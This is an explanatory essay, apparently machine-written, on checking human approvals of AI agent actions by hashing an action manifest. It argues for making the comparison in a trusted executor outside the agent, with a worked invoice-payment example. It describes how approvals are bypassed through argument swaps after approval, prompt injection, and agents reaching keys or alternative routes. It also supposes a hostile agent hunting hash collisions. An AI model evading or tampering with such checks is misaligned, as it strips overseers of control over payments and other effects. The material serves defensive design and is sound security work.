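# Checking the approval hash in a trusted executor outside the AI agent

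## Approvals, hashes and the gap before execution

An approval hash is a short fingerprint of one exact action that an AI agent has proposed and a person has approved. Storing the hash only labels the record of that approval. To detect whether the action has changed since then, a program has to recompute the hash just before the action runs, and it can refuse the action if the two hashes differ.

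An AI agent here means a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act on its output. The model only produces text, some of which takes the form of tool calls. A tool call gives the name of a function and the values for its arguments. A program around the model, called the runtime here and a harness or framework by other writers, passes the call on, collects the result and feeds it back to the model for the next step. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes the browser version of an agent as a loop of observing the page, thinking and acting. Because the browser stays logged in, the agent acts with the user's authority.

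Many runtimes pause the loop and ask a person for approval before an action that is hard to undo. In the Strands Agents toolkit's documentation, *Human in the Loop*, the prompt consists of the tool's name, a notice that the tool needs human approval, and the tool's input. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

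### From the click to the effect

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, writes the control loop of a coding agent as four steps: the model proposes, the runtime checks, the human approves, the tool executes. The whole arrangement rests on an assumption that designers seldom state:

the action A that the person approved = the action A′ that the tool executes

Nothing in the click makes this true. Time passes, and the action travels through several programs before it has any effect.

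Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives typical waits of minutes for a question that a tool server sends to the user, and of months or years for an approval inside a stored workflow. Instead of keeping the agent running for that long, the runtime saves the pending work, stops, and resumes it after the decision. The action changes form more than once during this process. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) lists a string on the approver's screen, a structured tool call in storage, a message that resumes the run, a reconstructed call, and finally the arguments that reach the tool.

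Kumar used mock transfers to test what can go wrong between approval and execution. In Agno's AgentOS, a server for running agents, a user who could continue the run but not approve anything requested a transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor. After an administrator approved it, the user continued the run with the same call identifier but changed the arguments to send 2,000 units to another destination. AgentOS matched the identifier but did not compare the arguments, so it ran the larger transfer. Seven tested releases did this, up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues later reproduced it on 3.1.3.

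In a second product, LangGraph's Agent Server, the swap came earlier. Under a custom permission policy, a user could replace the pending transfer after the approver had read it but before they clicked to approve. The period when a swap must be prevented therefore starts when the approver reads the action and continues after they click.

The command shown for approval can differ from the one that runs even without a delay between approval and execution. Kumar found that version 2026.2.23 of OpenClaw, an agent product, showed the approver a fragment of a shell command while the complete command, already prepared, did something else. The next release rejected commands with this mismatch.

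A system can pause and store a run without these problems. The OpenAI Agents SDK, which Kumar included as a control, refused changed arguments. Kumar chose the products for their different mechanisms, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problems are across the market. Kodathala and colleagues did a somewhat broader audit. They were able to measure whether an approved action could be changed before it ran in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them another party or program could change it.

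Security researchers have long called the delay problem the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. A program checks something, which then changes before the program acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied a version in which the agent does the checking, for example of a file that someone modifies before the agent uses it. One remedy was to rewrite the user's request so that the agent would confirm the current state immediately before acting. Together with two other remedies, this lowered the rate of such vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs* (2025).

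In an approval, the check happens when a person reads the proposed action, and the use happens when the action takes effect. The person is usually absent by then, so a program has to repeat the check for them. To do that, it needs an exact record of what they accepted.

### One payment, field by field

Take an agent that handles a company's invoices. It asks to pay 480.00 EUR to a supplier's account. A manager approves the payment at 10:00, and the approval is valid until 10:15. The payment is due to run at 10:07. (The quarter of an hour matches the sample approval in UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides.)

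An action manifest is a complete structured description of one action, including the tool, every argument, the target and the context. "Pay the supplier" is not enough, because it doesn't specify the amount or the account. Kodathala and colleagues, who call their manifest an effect descriptor, also exclude the agent's free-text explanation of the action, which the tool never runs.

Here is the manifest the manager approved, next to a version that a person or faulty software has since altered.

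| Field | What it fixes | Approved at 10:00 | Altered before 10:07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool | the function to call | pay_supplier | unchanged |
| amount | how much | 480.00 | **4800.00** |
| currency | in what money | EUR | unchanged |
| payee_account | who receives it | supplier-0417 | unchanged |
| debit_account | which account pays | company-main | unchanged |
| reference | the invoice | INV-2291 | unchanged |
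| principal | on whose authority | accounts-payable | unchanged |
| agent | which agent asked | invoice-agent | unchanged |
| run | in which run | run-58 | unchanged |
| SHA-256 digest | computed from all the fields above | a41f… | 9c07… |

The two digests are illustrative. They are invented values, not the output of a real computation, and they stand for much longer strings.

In this example, the 10:15 limit is part of the approval record, so it is not among the descriptor's fields. UT Austin's slides also put the expiry in the approval, whereas Kodathala and colleagues put it in the descriptor.

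European payment rules already apply a narrower form of this idea to human payers. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the code that authorizes a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. A manifest extends this to every field, so changing the debit account would change the digest just as changing the amount would.

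### Canonical form and digest

A hash function works on bytes, and the same manifest can be encoded as bytes in many ways. One program may write the amount first, while another writes the currency first or adds spaces. A person would read both versions the same way, but their digests would differ and a valid payment would fail its check. Canonicalization solves this by writing a manifest in one fixed form, so the same action always gives the same bytes.

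For JSON, a common text format for structured data, the usual scheme is the one that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define. It is an informational document and not an Internet standard. Its main rules are short. The program removes all whitespace between elements, sorts the field names at every level, writes numbers and strings in the one way that JavaScript writes them, and encodes the result as UTF-8. The approved manifest then becomes a single line:

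```
{"agent":"invoice-agent","amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR","debit_account":"company-main","payee_account":"supplier-0417","principal":"accounts-payable","reference":"INV-2291","run":"run-58","tool":"pay_supplier"}
```

The amount is in quotation marks because RFC 8785 treats a bare number as a double-precision floating-point value and rewrites it. For example, 4.50 becomes 4.5, and 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Rundgren and colleagues recommend strings for numbers that need more precision than that format provides, and a string is a sensible choice for money in any case. The designers must also fix the number of decimal places, because "480.00" and "480.0" are different strings with different digests.

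The scheme forbids duplicate field names because two programs could read different amounts from a manifest that lists the amount twice. It preserves the order of lists, so the same recipients in a different order produce a different digest. It does not normalize Unicode, which can encode an accented letter in several ways, so two supplier names that look identical on screen may not match.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which binds approvals to a digest, doesn't follow RFC 8785 when writing floating-point numbers. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. The error is on the safe side because it causes a refusal rather than a wrong payment, but it would still inconvenience whoever is waiting for the money.

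The canonical bytes go into a hash function, which maps a message of any length to a digest of fixed length. SHA-256 is the usual choice here, and its digests are 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The approval hash is the digest of the canonical manifest that the approver accepted. At 10:00 the approval hash is a41f….

A program that takes equal digests to mean equal manifests relies on the hash function's collision resistance and second-preimage resistance, both described in *Hash Functions*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. For SHA-256 its strength is 128 bits, so an attacker would need on the order of 2^128 attempts. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different input that matches the digest of a particular existing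 message, which is harder still. NIST's formula gives a strength of 256 − log₂(length in bits ÷ 512), or about 254 bits for the 214-byte manifest above.

Collision resistance is the hash property that matters most with agents, because the agent writes the manifest. A hostile agent could search for a harmless payment and a harmful one with the same digest, then submit the harmless one for approval. The search would take about 2^128 attempts, which is impractical, provided that the program compares the whole digest. If it compared only the four characters that fit on a screen, about one random manifest in 65,536 would match.

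### Who stands behind the digest

Computing a digest takes no secret, so anyone who can read the altered manifest can compute its digest, 9c07…. If the approved digest is in the same storage as the manifest, whoever altered the manifest can also overwrite the approved digest. The comparison would then succeed because both digests would be of the altered manifest, with its amount of 4,800.00 EUR. The approved digest therefore needs proof of where it came from, which cryptography can provide in two ways.

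A digital signature uses a pair of keys. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer computes the digest of the data and feeds it, with a private key, into the signature algorithm. Anyone can verify the result with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The signature is also evidence for outsiders, because an auditor with only the public key can confirm months later that the private key's holder signed a41f….

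A message authentication code, or MAC, uses one secret key that both sides share. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares. The common construction, HMAC, applies a hash function H twice:

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

M is the message, and K₀ is the secret key K adjusted to the block length of the hash function. opad and ipad are two fixed byte patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. MACs are fast and simple, but every program that can verify a tag can also make one. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) point out in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* that the assurance a MAC provides, unlike that of a signature, does not carry over to third parties. Any component given the key to check the manager's approval of the payment could therefore also forge an approval for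 9c07….

### Five parties at 10:07

Five parties take part in the payment.

- The agent writes the manifest and asks for the payment.
- The approver, here the manager, reads the manifest and decides.
- The approval service shows the manifest to the manager, records the decision, and puts a signature or a MAC on the approved digest.
- The executor holds the credentials for the company's bank account and sends the payment order.
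- The resource is the bank's payment system, where the money actually moves.

Real systems often merge some of these. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that is both approval service and executor and runs on a separate machine from the agent. They count it as trusted. In security writing, calling a component trusted means that the system's security fails if the component does, not that the component is reliable.

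A valid signature on a41f… proves what the manager approved at 10:00, but it doesn't control what leaves the company at 10:07. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between binding an authorization and binding an execution. According to the paper, a proof that a program generates when it requests authorization can't reflect conditions at run time, so closing the gap requires a trusted component that operates at run time.

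At 10:07 there are two digests, a41f… from the approval and 9c07… from the payment that is about to run. Comparing them takes one line of code. The manager has moved on to other work, but the agent, the approval service, the executor and the bank could each run that line. Not all of them could then stop the payment, and not all of them are guaranteed to handle every payment. Security engineers call a component that does both a reference monitor. Which of the four should compare the digests?

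## Why a check run by the agent itself is not a control

The agent looks like the most convenient of the four candidates. It wrote the manifest, it is still running at 10:07, and its runtime already has a step that forwards tool calls. A developer could add a few lines to that step to compare 9c07… with a41f… and stop the payment.

The case against this has three premises.

1. A control has to hold when the party under control makes a mistake, follows misleading text or acts against its instructions.
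2. The result of a check depends on whoever runs its code, supplies its inputs and holds its keys.
3. If the code, the inputs and the keys all lie within the agent's reach, the check holds only while the agent behaves well.

It follows that a check which the agent runs on itself gives no assurance in the case it exists for.

Language models are particularly vulnerable to misleading text because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. A sentence planted in a supplier's invoice can therefore work as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. If a planted sentence leads the agent to pay the wrong amount, that same agent would also be comparing the hashes.

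Anyone who controls the checking code, both digests or the approval service's key can get the 4,800.00 EUR payment past the check. They can change the code to report a match for any two digests. If they supply both digests, they can give an unmodified checker 9c07… twice. With the approval service's key, they can issue a valid approval for 9c07… without changing the code. A checker can still accept the proposed payment from the agent, as long as the approved digest comes from somewhere else with proof of its origin.

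Even a careful agent can run a useless check if someone else controls the inputs. Kodathala and colleagues recount two cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested it. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then verified their owner by asking for confirmation through the owner's Discord account, which an attacker might have controlled.

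A good result can also depend on the agent's restraint. In one of Wang's live tests, a checker refused a command, but the model could have got the same content by a route the checker did not cover. The model did not use that route, and its final message described this as a choice. Wang attributes the outcome partly to the model's behaviour, which the checker did not enforce.

### What lies within the agent's reach

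The agent's reach is everything it can read, write, run or answer, including the files and keys available to its account. Kodathala and colleagues define it formally. They write A for the agent and Reach(A) for the set of positions that the agent controls:

- its process memory and its context, which is the text the model is working from
- the tools it can call and the results that come back to it
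- any place where it can read or write text, such as its conversation with the user
- the machine it runs on
- any credential stored on that machine

Their A includes the runtime and the host machine as well as the model and its tools, so it is broader than the usual sense of "agent".

They then imagine an adversary who controls exactly Reach(A) and list six things the adversary might be able to do to an approval. The last column gives examples from the invoice payment.

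| The approval is… | if the adversary can… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| readable | observe or reconstruct an accepted response | the manager types a one-time code into the agent's chat |
| forgeable | compute an accepted response without the user | the agent can use the key that signs approvals |
| answerable | reply on the channel that carries the answer | the agent writes "yes" in its own chat |
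| overlayable | control what the approver sees by a route other than the manifest, outside an area marked as untrusted | the manager reads the agent's summary instead of the fields |
| substitutable | use the response for one action to run another | the approval of a41f… releases 9c07… |
| replayable | use one response for two executions, or in another session | the company pays the invoice twice |

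An approval is independent of the agent if, for every efficient adversary who controls Reach(A) and an honest user, the following probability is negligible:

Pr[some action Δ\* executes, and the user approved neither Δ\* nor a standing grant that covers Δ\*]

"Efficient" limits the adversary to feasible computation, so the definition doesn't fail merely because an impractically long search could find a hash collision. Kodathala and colleagues call a mechanism with any of the six weaknesses "single-factor with respect to the agent". The term "single-factor" comes from login security. A code from a phone adds protection because someone who steals the password doesn't have the phone, but if the user types the password and the code into the same fake login page, the thief gets both.

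Whether a control is independent of the agent depends on where its keys are stored and where its checks run, and the type of technology alone doesn't guarantee it. A passkey, which is a cryptographic key for signing in, can provide independence if it is stored on the manager's phone, but not if it is stored on the agent's own machine. If only the agent compares the digests, an adversary who controls the agent can skip the comparison and substitute a different payment for the approved one.

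### A prompt, a callback and a separate process

"The agent checks itself" can describe three quite different designs.

The simplest check an agent can run itself is an instruction telling the model to compare the payment's hash with the approved hash before paying. The model can write "the hashes match" without computing either hash. A developer can give it a hashing tool, but the instruction alone doesn't make the runtime wait for the tool's result before passing on the payment. Injected text that changes the amount can also tell the model to skip the comparison. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do, but they don't change what the program allows.

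A stronger design is a callback, a function that the developer writes and the runtime calls before it executes a tool. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, provides one called `canUseTool`, which handles the tool calls that earlier hooks and rules leave undecided. A callback is ordinary code, so it can compare two digests exactly, and it runs whether or not the model mentions hashes. But it shares its memory, account and files with the rest of the runtime. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an agent in the same process can carry out the approval procedure itself.

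Microsoft describes a similar limit in its own product, the Agent Governance Toolkit, which compares action digests. Kodathala and colleagues found it the strongest of the designs they tested from other developers. It rejected an action that had changed after approval. But Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation. Microsoft recommends adding a layer of containers, network policies and access management to catch attempts to escape.

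The third design moves the checker into a separate process, so the operating system keeps its memory apart from the agent's. But operating systems usually grant access to files by account. If the checker and the agent run under the same account, they generally have the same permissions, and the agent may still be able to access the checker's code, records and keys.

Wang's prototype, Approval Token, has this weakness. Separate processes issue and verify the tokens, and the protocol never passes the secret key to the model in a prompt or a tool result, but Wang concedes that the agent could still access the key in the pilot. A production system would need a real access boundary, which the pilot lacked, such as a separate service account, a secrets manager or a key held in hardware.

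The prototype blocked some kinds of misused approval in tests, but none of the tests included an agent trying to obtain the key. Wang calls this the most important remaining gap in the argument about who holds the key.

### An older rule about clients and servers

Web developers faced the same problem long before AI agents. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists it as *CWE-602*. The flaw occurs when a server relies on its client (the program at the user's end, such as a page in a browser) to carry out a check meant to protect the server. An attacker can change the values after the client has checked them, or change the client so that it no longer checks anything.

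MITRE gives the example of a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change a user's address. The client sends the second command only after a successful login, so the server carries it out without checking that the sender has logged in. An attacker can remove the login step from the client and send the address change directly. An executor has the same flaw if it pays because the agent reports that the approval hash matches.

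MITRE's entry recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. Developers still neglect this. A 2022 study cited in the entry found 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from 10 vendors, and several of those vendors had left authentication to the client.

A web client runs on a stranger's computer, while the invoice agent is the company's own software on the company's own machine. The agent should still be treated as untrusted, because its behaviour depends on the text it reads, and strangers write much of that text. A supplier who can't change the company's code can still influence the agent through the text of an invoice.

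### What the audit of ten runtimes measured

Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten runtimes handle approval. They tested nine, using a stand-in for the model so that its behaviour would not affect the results, and inspected the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two runtimes had two approval mechanisms each, so the results have twelve rows. The researchers did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary.

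Ten of the twelve rows fail independence because the approval step runs inside the agent's process. That process is part of Reach(A), so the agent can reach the approval. The researchers left this result out of their counts because it follows from the definition, not from an experiment. Of the other two rows, OpenClaw failed according to their reading of its code, and smolagents had no approval mechanism to assess.

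The binding test checked whether the action that runs is the one the person approved. It covered outsiders who can call the function that resumes a paused run and outsiders who can write to the storage where the paused run waits. A mechanism passed if it withstood both, was partial if it withstood only the first, and failed if someone who could resume the run could change what executed. Binding could be measured in eight rows, of which three passed, one was partial and four failed.

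| Mechanism | Binding | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | pass | ties each call identifier to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run with different ones |
| AutoGen, code approval | pass | executes exactly the code that the person approved |
| MCP Python SDK | pass | keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | partial | rejected all five mismatched confirmations, but someone who can write to the session store can change the arguments |
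| LangGraph | fail | runs whatever arguments the saved thread contains when it resumes |
| Agno | fail | runs whatever arguments the saved thread contains when it resumes |
| Pydantic AI | fail | runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, pre-call hook | fail, low severity | a later hook can change arguments that an earlier hook approved |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen and MCP rows thus pass on binding and fail on independence. The results differ because they depend on whom the check has to stop. Suppose a colleague of the manager may resume the invoice run but may not approve payments. The colleague can submit new arguments, but doesn't run the runtime's code and can't alter its memory. If the runtime compares the new arguments with the ones the manager approved, it will refuse 4,800.00 EUR, and the colleague can't prevent that.

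The check is a control over the colleague but not over the agent, because the agent can interfere with the comparison. It is still worth having, since in many companies more people can restart a task than can approve a payment. Kumar's product tests had already shown that some released products let another party change an approved action, while others did not.

A passing result on binding covers only changes to the action, and in five rows an approved call could still run twice. Kodathala and colleagues also note that the audit describes each runtime's documented approval feature, not everything a developer might build around it. A team can close several of the gaps by resuming runs only from a trusted service.

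### Objections

The definition puts the runtime inside Reach(A) whichever tools the agent has, so a check that runs there fails "by construction". This may overstate the practical danger for some agents. A developer might object that the model cannot edit its runtime's code, and that is a good objection if the agent's only tool is `pay_supplier`, which gives it no obvious way to change a callback.

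Many agents have much broader tools, though. A coding agent writes files and runs shell commands, often under the same account as its runtime, and rules about commands don't fully contain it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, so the same program run in another form may not match. Anthropic says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and recommends sandboxing to limit file and network access.

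According to a University of Vermont support page, Claude Code evaluates its permission rules inside its own process, whereas the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox's file limits, whatever the command does. These limits apply to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to every built-in tool. An operator can therefore put the checker beyond the agent's reach, but something outside the agent has to enforce that separation.

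A second model is a poor choice for comparing two digests, because an ordinary program does it exactly. A second model could instead judge whether a payment makes sense, but its judgement would still depend on what it reads. Kodathala and colleagues found this when they used 15 language models from 9 vendors to approve or refuse 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description of the action, and 98% when they saw a card that a trusted program had produced from the action itself.

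In one attack, the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they were shown the agent's description of it, but refused it when they were shown the card.

When the models saw the card, they refused 16% of the harmless requests, although placeholder text in the test material caused most of these refusals, and the rate without them would have been about 2%. Even with the card, the models caught only 88% of the cases where someone had replaced a value with a plausible alternative. A hash comparison detects the change however plausible the new value is. A payment of 4,800.00 EUR may look normal for that supplier, but its digest doesn't match the approved digest, a41f….

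A self-check does catch accidental mistakes. In Wang's tests, approved permissions led to effects beyond what they covered while the agent worked on harmless tasks, with no attacker or injected text, though Wang had set up the environments to expose this problem. If the runtime detects a changed amount at 10:06, it can ask the manager again without waiting for the executor to refuse.

MITRE recommends keeping client-side checks for similar reasons. They give users quick feedback and reduce server load. They can also help detect attacks, because an input that the client should have rejected is suspicious when it reaches the server. Similarly, if the runtime has a working check and 9c07… still reaches the executor, somebody should investigate the agent.

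But some honest mistakes defeat a self-check. If a bug overwrites the amount in the saved run and the runtime then computes both digests from that run, both will be for a payment of 4,800.00 EUR, and they will match. If the model itself does the rechecking, the benefit may be modest, as it was for the remedies in *Mind the Gap*.

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether attack success depends on where the person confirms an action. They compared approval on a separate phone with approval on the agent's machine, where trusted code displayed the same card. Attacks succeeded equally often in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the three differences came from an unrelated option to approve similar actions in advance. In both arrangements, a gateway outside the agent bound the approval to the action, and no trial tampered with the display on the agent's machine. The result therefore doesn't show that the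 agent can safely compare the hashes itself. Because the experiment didn't test that arrangement, the case for moving the comparison out of the agent rests on the argument about what the agent can reach, not on measured attack rates.

Moving the check to the executor helps even though the executor will have bugs too. A fault that makes the agent change a payment can also disable a check the agent runs itself, but if the executor runs the check, the changed payment gets through only if the executor has a fault of its own. A hostile agent may look for such a fault and send inputs that trigger it, so the separation also requires careful engineering.

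A checker for the executor would itself need checking, so every design eventually relies on some components that nothing else checks. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base and try to keep it small enough for people to examine. People can review and test a program with a narrow, fixed job, but nobody can inspect a language model's weights and establish that it will always compare two digests correctly.

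Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway in about 5,600 lines of Python, with 410 test functions in its repository. They analysed its protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. In their model, the agent is an adversary that chooses every tool call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send it any message.

Tamarin proved that an action runs only if a person approved that action or a grant covering it. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the owner of the device can register its first key, and that the approval page shows the action that the device signs. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. It also found an attack on a design where the person replies "yes" in the agent's own chat. The proof covers the protocol but not the Python code, so a programming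 error could still let the wrong payment through.

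## Where the comparison can be made

With the agent ruled out as its own checker, a program could still compare the digests at several places between the runtime and the bank. Security engineers judge such places by the standard of a reference monitor, an idea from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried about a legitimate user who writes a hostile program and runs it there. The proposed defence was a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

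- It is tamperproof.
- It is always invoked.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Under these conditions, any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamperproof and open to the same examination. For example, if the invoice system has a routine that pays anything under 50 EUR without approval, somebody has to examine that routine as carefully as the comparison itself.

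Complete mediation, a design principle from 1975, requires a check on every access to every object, during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. For the invoice payment, this includes the retry after a network error, the run that resumes after a crash, and the script an administrator uses to resend failed orders. The principle also calls for caution about remembered results. If the executor found a match at 10:05, it can't rely on that result at 10:07, because the amount may have changed.

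### After the agent's last influence, before the effect

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an execution boundary as the last point of control at which a system can still deny an action before it has an effect outside the system. A comparison made after that point can reveal a wrong payment but not prevent it.

The comparison can also be made too early. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) places the boundary after the last point at which the agent's reasoning influences the proposed action. If the comparison comes before that point, the agent can change the amount after the comparison succeeds.

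Together, the two definitions give a rule for placement. Let *a* be the last moment when the agent can change anything that determines the payment, *c* the moment of the comparison, and *e* the moment when the money moves. The comparison protects the payment only if

a < c < e

The digests should be compared at a point after which nothing the agent influences can change the action. If the agent can edit the order until it leaves the company, no such point exists, and the designers have to create one. They can have the executor make a private copy of the order, compare that copy's digest with the approved digest, and send the same copy to the bank.

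The agent can influence a payment indirectly, without changing the manifest. The manifest names the payee as supplier-0417, and some program has to turn that into a bank account number. If the program looks the number up after the comparison, in a table that the agent can edit, the agent can redirect the money while the digest stays a41f…. The designers can prevent this by putting the account number in the manifest or by keeping the table where the agent can't edit it.

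### Five places for one comparison

The comparison is easiest to add in a library inside the agent's process. The developer wraps `pay_supplier` in a function that compares the digests and then calls the bank, which needs no network traffic and no new service. But the process holds the bank credential, so the agent's code can call the bank without the wrapper, and any code in the process can overwrite the wrapper. The amount can also change at any time until the order leaves. Even if the library is only thirty lines long, a reviewer would have to examine everything that shares its memory before relying on it. The library therefore meets none of the three conditions.

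A hook in the runtime does somewhat better, because it runs before every tool call and a developer can't forget it for one tool. But it doesn't cover what happens inside a tool. If the agent runs a shell command that starts a payment program, the hook receives the text of the command, not the order that the program sends to the bank. Code that runs after the hook may also change the arguments, as a later hook could in CrewAI. The runtime typically holds the credential or can read it, and the agent can typically reach the runtime, so the hook isn't tamperproof. A hook takes little work to add, but a company with three runtimes has to maintain three of them.

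Moving the comparison to a gateway on another machine puts the code, records and keys out of the agent's reach, provided that the agent has no account there. If the gateway only answers "approved" and leaves the agent to make the payment, the amount can change after the answer. Forwarding the order that it compared prevents the agent from changing it, although a program between the gateway and the bank still could. The gateway also has to be the only route to the bank, because an agent with a working bank key and a network connection to the bank can bypass it.

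A team can review a gateway as small as Kodathala and colleagues', but one that also translates protocols, scores risks and evaluates policies is harder to examine. A gateway also adds a network hop and a new service to the company's system, and if that service fails, every payment stops.

The executor, the program that performs the operation, can compare the digests just before the order leaves the company. It has the order in the form it will send, and it holds the bank credential. If nobody else has a copy of that credential, every payment that uses it passes through the executor. Running the executor on a separate machine protects it from the agent, and giving it a single narrow job keeps it small.

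Something can still go wrong in the few lines of code between the comparison and the sending. Wu and colleagues list it as a separate condition that the program must carry out exactly the action it checked. This placement also duplicates work, because a company with separate executors for payments, emails and software deployments needs the comparison, the canonicalization rules and a way to verify approvals in all three. It can reduce the duplication by making one gateway the executor for several tools, as Kodathala and colleagues did.

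The last place to make the comparison is the bank's own interface, where it covers every order to the bank, whichever program sent it and however that program got the credential. A stolen key would be useless without an approval for the exact payment. The agent can't tamper with the bank's software, but the company has to take the third condition on trust because it can't examine that software. The bank also has to accept the company's signed approvals and compute the digest in the same way.

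| Where the digests are compared | Always invoked? | Tamperproof against the agent? | Small enough to examine? | What can change afterwards | Who holds the credential | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | no | no | no, because it shares memory with everything else | every field | the agent's process | almost none |
| Hook in the runtime | only for calls through the runtime | usually not | no, for the same reason | arguments that later code handles, and anything inside a tool | usually the runtime | one hook per runtime |
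| Gateway on another host | only if it is the sole route | yes | depends on its other duties | every field if it only advises; little if it forwards the order itself | the gateway or a program behind it | a network hop and a critical service |
| Program that performs the operation | yes, if it has the only copy of the credential | yes, if it runs outside the agent's reach | yes, if it does one job | only what its own code does before sending | this program | one comparison per executor |
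| The bank's interface | yes | yes | not by the company | only the bank's internal processing | usually the executor | needs the bank's cooperation |

The executor is the best default place for the comparison because the company controls it and it is the placement that can meet all three conditions. The company can't usually choose what its bank checks, but a check by the bank is a useful addition where the bank offers one.

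### Other routes to the same payment

An executor protects only the payments that go through it. If the agent also has a browser logged in to the bank's website, or can write to a folder from which the accounting system sends payment files every night, it can move 4,800.00 EUR without the approval hash being checked. Wu and colleagues therefore limit their claims. In their terms, whether every route crosses the boundary is a property of the deployment, and a correct checking protocol can't establish it.

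Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a precise version of the requirement. Their system, SpecHarness, turns written instructions for an agent into requirements that a separate program enforces. They call the action surface closed for an action *a* under this condition:

Closed(a) ⇔ for every available path π: if π can produce an effect equivalent to a, then π is governed by the authorization of a, or π is denied

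A company can therefore either route browser payments through the same comparison or block the agent's access to the bank's website. Leaving browser payments unchecked because the agent is supposed to use `pay_supplier` doesn't satisfy the definition.

Li and colleagues tested their own controls with 1,628 cases, including attempts to get around them. The controls handled 1,617 correctly. None of the 220 attempts at direct access got through, and neither did any of the malformed requests or outdated tokens. The 11 bypasses came from less obvious places:

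- 4 of 132 cases involving subprocesses, which are programs that another program starts
- 3 of 264 involving the handling of file paths
- 2 of 176 involving an alternative path
- 2 of 176 involving a fallback path

The researchers then excluded the affected routes from their guarantee. Of 250 mandatory requirements, 110, or 44%, qualified for a check before the action. SpecHarness checked the other 56% after the action, in isolated channels where a bad result could still be caught and repaired. That is reasonable for the files and documents in the test tasks, but a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse.

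Their audit also depends on a map of the routes that the agent can take. It does not test routes missing from the map, and the guarantee explicitly excludes undeclared external channels. Low bypass counts are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because the most dangerous route may not be on the map.

Designers can rely less on a complete list of routes to the company's bank account. Nearly every route requires a credential that the bank accepts. Preventing the agent from reading that credential or using a session opened with it blocks many routes at once, including some that nobody has listed.

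### Keeping the credential with a custodian

To let an agent use a service, developers usually give it a reusable key, an arrangement that *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls "authorization by exposure." One successful prompt injection can then expose the account for as long as the key works. *SUDP* cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (packaged instructions and tools) that found exploitable and persistent credential leaks in 520 of them.

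Their alternative, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, separates the right to request one use of a secret from possession of it. For the payment, the agent is the requester, the manager is the authorizer, and a third party called the custodian keeps the bank credential.

1. The agent makes its normal call to the bank's interface, but with an opaque reference in place of the credential. The reference names the credential and gives no power to use it.
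2. Software at the boundary converts the call into a canonical operation *o*, which includes the method, the fields that matter and a digest of the message body. The custodian issues a random value *r* that works only once.
3. The manager's device displays *o*. If the manager agrees, the device signs a value β that depends on both *r* and *o*.
4. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received and verifies the signature. It then adds the credential, sends the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

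The signed value is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where H is again a hash function and the label is a fixed text that stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose. If the amount changes to 4,800.00 after the manager signs, H(o) changes, the custodian gets a different β, and the signature fails. Here the custodian does the comparison, and it is also the component that can pay.

The custodian encrypts the stored credential, and the decryption key comes from the same action on the manager's device that produces the signature. An attacker who copies the custodian's disk therefore can't use the credential, but one who controls the custodian's memory during a payment can, and Yu and colleagues suggest protected hardware for that case.

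The protocol doesn't fix where the custodian runs, so it can be a local proxy, a hosted proxy, an operating system service, a hardware security module or the resource itself. But the protocol does require the requester's side of the boundary to enclose everything the model's output can steer, including the model's runtime, the tool scheduler, the tool clients and any memory the agent can see. A custodian inside the runtime would bring back the original problem.

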